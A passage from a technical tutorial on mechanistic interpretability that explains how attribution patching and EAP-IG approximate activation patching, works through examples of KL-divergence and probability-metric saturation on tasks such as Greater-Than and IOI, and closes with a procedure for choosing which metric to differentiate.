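Each bracket is a standard attribution patching estimate for the log-probability of one token, and a single backward pass computes it for every component. The sum needs one such pass for each token in the vocabulary, so in practice a researcher would have to choose or sample tokens. Sampling them by probability could be very noisy, because an unlikely token can contribute most of the sum. For example, if Mary and John are the only answers and the logit difference d is 4, John's term makes up 98% of the sum even though John's probability is under 2%.

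### Averaging the gradient along the path

Suppose again that a patch lowers d from 4 to 0 in the two-answer model. The KL divergence rises to 0.603, while the first-order estimate is 0 and the Fisher term is 0.141. The Fisher term is too small because it is based on the curvature at d = 4, and the curvature is much larger near d = 0.

Integrated gradients, a method from work on which inputs drive a prediction, uses the slope along the whole path from a to a + δ:

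Δ = ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + αδ) · δ dα.

For a single component this is exact, but in practice researchers average the slope at a few points. The slope of the KL divergence with respect to d is σ(d) − 0.982. Dividing the path into five equal parts and taking the slope at the middle of each gives:

| d | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | −0.009 | −0.039 | −0.101 | −0.213 | −0.383 |

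The average slope is −0.149. Multiplying by the change in d, −4, gives 0.597, which is within about 1% of the true value.

Using only the slope at the corrupted end is much less accurate. That slope is −0.482, so the estimated fall in divergence as d rises from 0 to 4 is 1.93. The true fall is 0.603, the largest possible because KL divergence can't be negative. Averaging the estimates from the two ends gives 0.964, half of 1.93, because the estimate from the clean end is zero.

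### How EAP-IG works

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined EAP with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, scores the connection from component u to component v as follows:

1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts, and record the difference in u's output, z′_u − z_u.
2. Blend the token embeddings of the two prompts in m steps, from mostly corrupted to fully clean.
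3. Run the model on each blend and backpropagate the metric to v's input.
4. Average the m gradients and multiply the result by the difference in u's output.

This takes m forward and backward passes for all connections together. When the metric is KL divergence, its gradient is generally nonzero at the blends. The researchers call this version EAP-IG-KL.

The last of the m blends is the clean prompt, where the gradient of KL divergence is zero. With m = 1, EAP-IG is therefore the same as EAP, and its KL estimates are all zero. With m = 5, one of the five gradients is always zero. In the two-answer example, using these five points gives 0.423, which is 30% too low. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses the midpoints of the steps instead, which takes no extra computation. The midpoint version's error shrinks with the square of the number of steps, while the original version's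 shrinks only in proportion to the number.

Even with midpoints, some steps can fall on a flat part of the path and add little to the total. In the example, the two midpoints closest to the clean run contribute only 6%. *EAP-GP* (2025) replaces the straight line with a path and uses the gradients to adjust it.

### Moving every component at once

More steps make EAP-IG's integral more accurate, but that integral differs from the one needed to compute the activation patching effect. Interpolating between the clean and corrupted embeddings changes every component at once, so each component's score also includes its interactions with the rest of the model.

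For example, suppose the metric is the product of two activations, both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Corrupting either one alone lowers the metric by 1, and ordinary attribution patching from the clean run correctly gives each a score of −1. If the gradient is instead averaged while both activations move together from their clean to their corrupted values, it is one half, so each gets a score of −0.5. These two scores add up to the effect of corrupting both activations, but each is half the effect of corrupting that activation alone.

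With KL divergence, the mismatch occurs even in a linear network. Suppose two components each lower d by 2, together taking it from 4 to 0. Patching one alone gives a divergence of 0.073. Integrating along the joint path gives each component a score of 0.30, which is half the joint divergence of 0.603 and about four times the component's isolated effect. With ten components that each lower d by 0.4, each has an isolated effect of 0.0016 and a score of 0.060, about 37 times as large. The divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so the joint effect of many small patches is much larger than the sum of their separate effects.

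The scores can even be negative, although no patch to the clean run can give a negative divergence. If one component lowers d by 5 and another raises it by 1, the second gets a score of −0.15 because it moves a partly corrupted output back towards the clean one. Patching it alone gives a divergence of +0.007.

For components inside the network, multiplying the average gradient by the total difference isn't an exact integral, because their activations generally don't move in a straight line the way the embeddings do. The blended embeddings may also be unusual inputs. Syed and colleagues suspected this in their docstring experiment, where other badly estimated connections came from the embeddings.

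*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, distinguishes this version, EAP-IG-inputs, from EAP-IG-activations, which blends the components' own activations one layer at a time. The second version is closer to activation patching but needs a separate set of runs for each layer. Components in the same layer are still blended at the same time, so their interactions affect the scores.

### Faithful circuits and accurate estimates

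Hanna and colleagues mainly evaluated EAP-IG by the faithfulness of its circuits. To measure faithfulness, they ran the clean prompt, corrupted every connection outside the circuit at once, and checked how much of the behaviour remained. A score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the model on the corrupted prompt. They measured performance with a logit or probability difference, even for circuits found with KL divergence.

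They tested GPT-2 small on six tasks, using circuits containing up to 2,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. They also built circuits from activation patching scores, which have no approximation error.

- On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 connections. EAP-IG and EAP-IG-KL avoided this by giving a high score to the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, which EAP had missed.
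- On hypernyms, where the model completes phrases such as "diamonds, and other", EAP-IG-KL found a fully faithful circuit with 2,000 connections. EAP's circuit of that size was only about halfway there.
- On IOI, circuits from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6, while activation patching quickly passed 0.8. This gap appeared with the logit difference but not with KL divergence.

On the hypernym task, circuits built from exact activation patching scores were less faithful than EAP-IG-KL's circuit, whichever metric the patching used. Faithfulness therefore doesn't measure how well a method's scores agree with activation patching. The researchers warn that EAP-IG-KL may have achieved its high faithfulness by leaving out important heads that work against the right answer.

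Moving all the components together may help with faithfulness. The test corrupts thousands of connections at once, so a score that includes interactions could be more useful than one that measures each connection alone. In the two-component example, the joint scores add up to the full divergence of 0.603, while the isolated effects add up to 0.146.

Hanna and colleagues also compared EAP and EAP-IG scores with those from activation patching. EAP-IG had the higher correlation on every task, always above 0.8. But its total error was only slightly smaller than EAP's, and it ranked the full set of connections less accurately, as measured by Kendall's τ. EAP-IG's highest-ranked connections overlapped more with activation patching's than EAP's did, but only for roughly the first 50. Its τ can be lower despite the higher correlation and better overlap because τ depends mostly on the thousands of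 connections with almost no effect. The comparison didn't include EAP-IG-KL, so the high correlations don't show that EAP-IG-KL's scores match the true KL effects.

Computing the integral more accurately also seemed to do little for faithfulness. On the three tasks where the researchers varied the number of steps, three steps worked about as well as 50. Averaging the clean and corrupted gradients matched EAP-IG on every task except subject-verb agreement. Under KL divergence, this average would rank the connections in the same order as the corrupted gradient alone, because the clean gradient is zero.

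### Later results with KL divergence

In *Beyond Patching* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues note that EAP-IG-KL suits tasks with several acceptable answers. They also argue that researchers typically judge circuits by KL divergence, so scoring connections with it optimises the right quantity. That is true of ACDC, but Hanna and colleagues judged circuits by task metrics, as do Zhang and colleagues themselves. Zhang and colleagues list as a drawback that KL divergence can't distinguish changes that help the right answer from changes that hurt it.

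Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, compared the two kinds of score on circuits judged by KL divergence, which should favor EAP-IG-KL. The table shows how many connections EAP-IG needed in GPT-2 small to reach a faithfulness of 0.9, with a limit of 3,000.

| Behaviour | Scored by logit difference | Scored by KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Greater-Than | 100 | 100 |
| Docstring | 2,000 | Not reached |
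| Gendered pronouns | 100 | 100 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 700 | 700 |
| Acronyms | 100 | 100 |
| Simple syllogism | Not reached | Not reached |
| Opposite syllogism | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Capital cities | Not reached | 3,000 |
| Multiple choice | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Scoring by KL divergence was worse on three behaviours, better on one and no different on the other six. Khadka used only 20 prompt pairs per behaviour, and the circuit sizes are in coarse steps, so small differences wouldn't show. Still, matching the score to the test showed no sign of helping. ACDC found much smaller circuits on most of these behaviours, such as 211 connections for IOI, but it needed 11,918 forward passes.

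The form of the KL gradient may explain why the two columns are so similar. Away from the clean run, it is a weighted sum of the logits' gradients, with weights p(t) − p_clean(t), which are negative for tokens that have lost probability and positive for those that have gained it. In GPT-2 small, swapping the second name in an IOI prompt lowers Mary's probability from about 0.49 to 0.03, and by symmetry John's should rise to about one half. The KL gradient at the corrupted run is then roughly minus half the gradient of the logit difference. KL divergence doesn't require choosing a wrong answer, because the pair of prompts already determines which token gains probability.

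The true KL effect of a patch to the clean run has no direction, but the same formula shows that the gradient at a blend does, because it compares tokens that have gained probability with tokens that have lost it.

EAP-IG scores can also differ greatly from those of RelP, another fast method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared the two methods on six tasks, using log-probability as the metric. The average rank correlation between the methods' scores for attention heads and MLP layers was only 0.36, so they can't both closely match activation patching's ranking. The EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks overlapped more than the EAP-IG and RelP circuits of the same task did.

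This matters most when researchers use the scores directly instead of a circuit they have tested. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, applied EAP-IG with KL divergence to addition problems in Gemma-2-2B. For answers with several tokens, Sun summed the KL divergence over the tokens, giving the model the correct earlier tokens each time. Sun then compared the rankings of about 79,000 connections across problems with different numbers of digits. The problems formed roughly five groups, and the model's accuracy sometimes changed by more than 20 percentage points when the longer number came second instead of first.

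These rankings include all the connections with tiny effects, for which Hanna and colleagues found EAP-IG less accurate than EAP. Similar errors on similar problems could make two rankings look alike, so the groups may reflect the method as well as the model. Measuring a sample of connections in each group with activation patching would show how much the method contributes.

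## Choosing the metric to differentiate

A researcher can differentiate one metric and report effects in another. This helps when the metric that best describes a behaviour is a poor one to differentiate. The Greater-Than task is a good example because it has many right answers and researchers usually score it with probabilities.

### How the Greater-Than score saturates

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, introduced the task with prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1742 to the year 17". Any two-digit year from 43 to 99 is a right answer. Their main score is the probability difference

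D = P_R − P_W,

where P_R is the total probability of the right years and P_W is that of the years from 00 to 42. It can range from −1 to 1. Over 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small averaged 0.817, with a standard deviation of 0.193. A score one standard deviation above the average would be 1.01, which is impossible, so the scores can't be symmetric around the average. Many of them are probably close to 1, with a tail of much lower ones.

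Let S = log(P_R / P_W). If all the probability is on two-digit years, then D = tanh(S/2), and the slope of D with respect to S is (1 − D²)/2. This slope falls from 0.5 at D = 0 to 0.17 at D = 0.817 and 0.02 at D = 0.98. The table shows the effect of a patch that lowers the logit of every right year by the same amount, which lowers S by that amount.

| Clean score D | Change in S | True change in D | Estimate from the clean run | Shortfall |
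|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.817 | −0.5 | −0.102 | −0.083 | 18% |
| 0.817 | −3 | −1.155 | −0.499 | 57% |
| 0.98 | −0.5 | −0.013 | −0.010 | 22% |
| 0.98 | −3 | −0.317 | −0.059 | 81% |

A change of −3 in S is large but realistic. When Hanna and colleagues gave their whole Greater-Than circuit inputs in which the start year ended in 01, the average score fell from 0.817 to −0.366, which requires a drop of about 3.1 in S.

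### The log-odds of two answer sets

S is a better quantity to differentiate than D. Written in terms of the logits, it is

S = log Σ exp z(t) − log Σ exp z(t),

where the first sum runs over the right years and the second over the wrong ones. The softmax denominator cancels, just as it does in a logit difference. If each set contains one token, S is the logit difference. If the right set contains one token and the wrong set contains all the others, S is the log-odds that Kramár and colleagues tried in an appendix.

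The gradient of S is a weighted average of the gradients of the right years' logits minus a weighted average of the gradients of the wrong years' logits. Within each set, a year's weight is its share of the set's total probability. The weights in each set add up to 1 however confident the model is, so the gradient doesn't shrink toward zero as P_R approaches 1. The estimate for S is exact in all four rows of the table.

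However, S isn't fully linear. Its second-order metric error is half the variance of the logit changes within the right set, minus half the variance within the wrong set. If there are 50 equally likely right years and a patch raises the logit of one of them by 5, the gradient estimate of the rise in S is 0.1, but the true rise is 1.37.

In GPT-2 small, the direct effects of the circuit's attention heads should be more likely to cause this error than those of two of the late MLP layers. The heads mainly raise the logit of the start year, which is a single wrong answer, while the two MLP layers raise the logits of the years above it as a group.

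Zhang and Nanda used the sum of the logits for all later years minus the sum for all earlier years, a score that is linear in the logits. For a start year of 1742, there are 57 later years and 42 earlier ones, so adding 1 to every logit raises the score by 15 without changing the output probabilities. Using averages instead of sums fixes this. But the score would still give the year 99 as much weight as 43, although GPT-2's probabilities drop 15 to 20 years after the start year.

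S ignores tokens that aren't two-digit years, so it can't detect a patch that makes the model stop predicting years. The probability difference can, and Hanna and colleagues mention this sensitivity in their advice on metrics. A researcher who needs it can add a second quantity, the log-odds T that the next token is a two-digit year at all. The two quantities determine the original score exactly:

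D = σ(T) · tanh(S/2).

No published attribution patching study appears to use the log-odds between two answer sets when there are several right answers, so the case for it rests on this derivation. Similar metrics appear in other work. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* proves that, with one right token, the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the logits stays bounded away from zero. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) sums the probabilities of "I can't" written with two different apostrophes into a single refusal score, but uses it as a regression target.

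### Published advice on metrics

The published advice is about activation patching, but it favours the same metrics as the gradient argument. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when metrics disagree, because components add vectors to the residual stream. A component that always adds 1 to the logit difference scores about 1 regardless of the other components, but its effect on a probability depends on the probability's starting value.

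They also suggest computing several metrics, because the extra computation is small compared with running the model, and agreement between metrics is stronger evidence than any single metric. They think the choice matters most when researchers are searching for components, and less when they are confirming a finished circuit, where all reasonable metrics should agree.

Zhang and Nanda advise against using probability as the metric because it can miss components that work against the right answer. On the Greater-Than task, it also missed a component that helps. When they restored heads one at a time in GPT-2 small, they found five helpful heads with the logit-based score but three with the total probability of the right years. One of the two heads that probability missed, head 9 in layer 6, belongs to Hanna and colleagues' circuit.

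Zhang and Nanda also examined a metric from earlier work on arithmetic, whose main term divides the change in probability by the starting probability. Very small starting probabilities inflated the effects and made them look concentrated in a few layers. This metric would be especially bad for attribution patching because its gradient at the starting point equals that of the log-probability. If a patch raises the probability from 0.0005 to 0.5, the true effect is 999, but attribution patching would estimate only 6.9 even if the log-probability rose linearly.

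The logit difference also has a drawback: it requires a wrong answer, and the choice of wrong answer changes what the metric measures. In the EAP-IG experiments, Hanna and colleagues corrupted IOI prompts by replacing the repeated name with a third name. This leaves John and Mary about equally likely in the corrupted prompt, so patching shows which components create a preference for Mary, rather than which ones reverse the preference, as it does with the name swap. For the prompt "Tirana, the capital of", the researchers subtracted the logit of the corrupted prompt's country, such as Brazil. Subtracting the logit of a neighbouring country would give more weight to components that distinguish Albania from similar countries.

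The logit difference also does not change when a patch moves both answers' logits equally. This helps when studying which name the model picks, but not when studying why it predicts a name at all. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn of false positives. The corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability, so a patch that merely damages the model can lower that answer's logit and look like a recovery. They recommend checking the two answers separately.

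The same EAP-IG experiments provide weak evidence about whether the metric affects gradient methods in practice. Hanna and colleagues used logit differences for three tasks and probability differences for the other three. Plain EAP fell furthest behind EAP-IG on subject-verb agreement and hypernyms, which both used probability differences, as one would expect if saturation hurt EAP. But on Greater-Than, which also used a probability difference, EAP was only about 0.1 less faithful at small circuit sizes, while on capital cities, which used a logit difference, it was at least 0.2 less faithful. Hypernyms are also hard for GPT-2 small, so its probabilities on that task are unlikely to be near their ceiling. Each task had only one task-specific metric, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the metric from that of the task.

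### What recent papers differentiate

Papers from 2025 and 2026 use a range of metrics, and few explain their choice. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) does. It pairs each sum with its subtraction, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22, records the model's own answer to each, and measures how strongly the model prefers one answer over the other. The paper's reason for using the model's own answers is that the correct answers would find the components that would produce the right result, even when the model gets most problems wrong. Pairing the problems gives the metric two natural answers to compare, but it doesn't address saturation.

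Other recent papers follow each task's conventions. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) scores Greater-Than by the total probability of the valid years. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) differentiates the logit difference for IOI and the probability difference for Greater-Than. It compares an ordinary GPT-2 small with a version trained to resist adversarial attacks, and their average Greater-Than scores are 0.671 and 0.442 respectively. If all the probability is on the years, the slopes with respect to S at these scores are 0.27 and 0.40, so the same change in S would look almost 50% larger in the adversarially trained model.

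Elimadi also compares how many features the two models use, where a feature is a pattern that a separate network extracts from the activations. The main count is the number of features active on the task's prompts. It doesn't use attribution, so the metric can't affect it. A secondary count is the number of features that account for a given share of the total attribution. Multiplying every feature's attribution by the same factor doesn't change these shares, but the slope differs between prompts, so the weighting can still affect this count. Elimadi treats the Greater-Than result as secondary because the two models aren't equally good at the task.

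Li and Subramani use the log-probability of the correct answer, summed over its tokens, and give no reason for this choice. Their five models all get 100% of the IOI prompts right, so the clean gradients may often be small. They note that near-zero gradients make the ordinary estimate unreliable, so they average gradients along a path. For RelP, they instead take the gradient at the corrupted prompt. Under log-probability, path averaging and RelP therefore weight the competing tokens differently, which may partly explain why their scores agree so poorly.

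Choosing answers is harder for open-ended behaviour. Chebrolu, Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Conversations*, looked for layers involved in empathy in Llama 3.1-8B. One clean prompt describes floods that destroyed villages, and its expected answer is "devastating". The corrupted prompt describes a child's death, and its expected answer is "fine". "Fine" isn't a natural answer to either prompt, and the prompts describe different events, so a large effect on the logit difference between "devastating" and "fine" may have little to do with empathy.

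For refusals, *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the token "I", which often begins a refusal, with one alternative first token. It acknowledges that attribution patching works poorly on behaviour that spans several tokens.

Software is unlikely to settle which metric to differentiate. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents a library whose recommended default method is EAP-IG, but the formula for EAP-IG differentiates an unspecified "task metric".

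### Applying the softmax exactly

Attribution patching normally replaces the whole calculation with its tangent, including the softmax. But the softmax has a known formula that is cheap to compute, so a researcher can use the gradient only as far as the logits:

1. Estimate the change in each logit, u(t) = ∇z(t) · δ.
2. Add these changes to the logits of the run that receives the patch.
3. Compute the metric from the new logits and subtract its original value.

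This removes the metric error but not the network error in the estimated logits. The gradient of KL divergence is zero on the clean run, but the estimated divergence is still nonzero because the estimated logits differ from the clean ones.

The drawback is that a backward pass differentiates only one number, so covering every logit in GPT-2 would take about 50,000 backward passes per prompt. Even covering just the 100 two-digit years would take 100 backward passes, which use about as much compute as 200 forward passes. Computing the exact effects of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small by activation patching takes only 144 forward passes. Forward-mode differentiation gives the changes in all the logits in one pass, but only for one component at a time, so it saves no compute over activation patching.

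Grouping the tokens keeps the number of backward passes small. The probabilities of K groups depend on only K − 1 log-odds, so K − 1 passes are enough. Greater-Than needs three groups (right years, wrong years and everything else), and therefore two passes, one for S and one for T. The formula for D then converts the estimates into a probability difference. For a clean score of 0.817 and a fall of 3 in S, this gives the true change of −1.155, whereas the ordinary estimate is −0.499. If network error makes the estimated fall in S only 2.5, the formula gives −0.92, which is 20% too small. With the same error, the ordinary estimate would be 64% too small.

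When there is a single right answer, one backward pass through its log-odds may be enough, since the probability is the sigmoid of the log-odds. Suppose a patch lowers Mary's logit by 5 in the average clean IOI run. The true change in log-probability is −4.33. Differentiating the log-probability directly gives an estimate of −2.55, while estimating the log-odds and then converting to log-probability gives −4.33.

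The accuracy of the conversion depends on how the tokens are grouped, however. If the patch raises John's logit by 5 instead, the true change is −1.12, but the converted log-odds give only −0.07 because John is one of thousands of tokens in the "everything else" group. Putting John in a separate group takes one more backward pass and gives the exact change.

Adding a neuron's ordinary estimates over all positions gives the estimate for patching every position together, but converted estimates can't be added this way. The researcher has to add the estimated changes in log-odds first, convert the total, and then average over prompts. These results come from the formulas alone, so the method would still be worth testing on a real model.

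### When the choice matters

The choice of metric makes little difference when effects are small, because the curves for probability and log-probability are nearly straight over a short range. Zhang and Wang give a similar explanation for the almost identical errors under these two metrics on their 128 neurons.

The choice of metric also has little effect on signed rankings for a single prompt, as long as the metrics compare the same answers. For example, if all the probability is on two-digit years, D and S rank the Greater-Than estimates identically because their gradients differ only by a common factor.

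The choice matters much more for large effects on prompts where the model is confident, and for averages over prompts. The slope for a Greater-Than prompt with a score of 0.62, one standard deviation below GPT-2's average, is 15 times the slope for a prompt with a score of 0.98. An average of clean-run estimates therefore mostly reflects the prompts where the model is less confident, and this can reverse a ranking, as in the earlier two-prompt example.

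Reported effect sizes also depend on the metric, especially in comparisons between models or training checkpoints. If further training raises D from 0.67 to 0.98, the slope of D with respect to S falls from 0.27 to 0.02. Every component's estimated effect on D would then shrink by more than 90%, even if its effect on S hadn't changed.

A better metric can't fix errors that come from the network, such as those for MLP outputs in GPT-2 large. For these errors, a different gradient rule, such as RelP's, is more useful.

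### A procedure

1. **Fix the question.** Decide which outcomes to compare before looking at any gradients. "Why Mary and not John?" and "why a name at all?" have different answers. If the model often fails the task, comparing its own answers to the two prompts may be more informative than using the correct answer.

2. **Check the probabilities on each prompt.** Record the probability of the right answers in both the clean and the corrupted run. An average can hide a mixture of confident and uncertain prompts. Under log-probability, a prompt with p = 0.99 has one fiftieth of the slope of a prompt with p = 0.5.

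3. **Choose the base point.** Take the gradient at the clean run to estimate which components the behaviour needs, and at the corrupted run to estimate which components can restore it. Switching direction to get a larger gradient also changes the question. If the metric is saturated at the chosen base point, change the metric.

4. **Differentiate a quantity that doesn't saturate there.** The table lists reasonable defaults.

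| Question | Quantity to differentiate | Backward passes per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer against one wrong answer | Logit difference | 1 |
| Several right answers against several wrong ones | Log-odds of the two sets | 1 |
| One right answer with no natural alternative | Log-odds of that answer | 1 |
| A change in probability | Log-odds, then the exact softmax | One fewer than the number of token groups |
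| Any change in the output | KL divergence, averaged along a path | One per step, often 5 |

When the result depends on a chosen wrong token, it helps to repeat the estimate with another plausible wrong token. A component whose rank changes a lot may be specific to one pair of answers.

5. **Patch a sample exactly.** Include components with small, medium and large estimates, because those with the largest estimates aren't typical of the rest. Report the agreement in the quantity that was differentiated, or after conversion if the method applies the softmax exactly. Give both an error in size and a measure of ranking, since a method can do well on one and badly on the other. If agreement is poor even for a logit difference, the network is the more likely cause.

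6. **Verify the top candidates in the metric that matters.** This can be a probability, a KL divergence or even accuracy, because activation patching doesn't need a gradient. The logits saved from each patched run give all of these metrics without another run. Check the signs as well as the sizes: *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) warns that a component with a positive estimate can have a negative true effect. The list should extend some way past the intended cut-off, to catch underestimated components.
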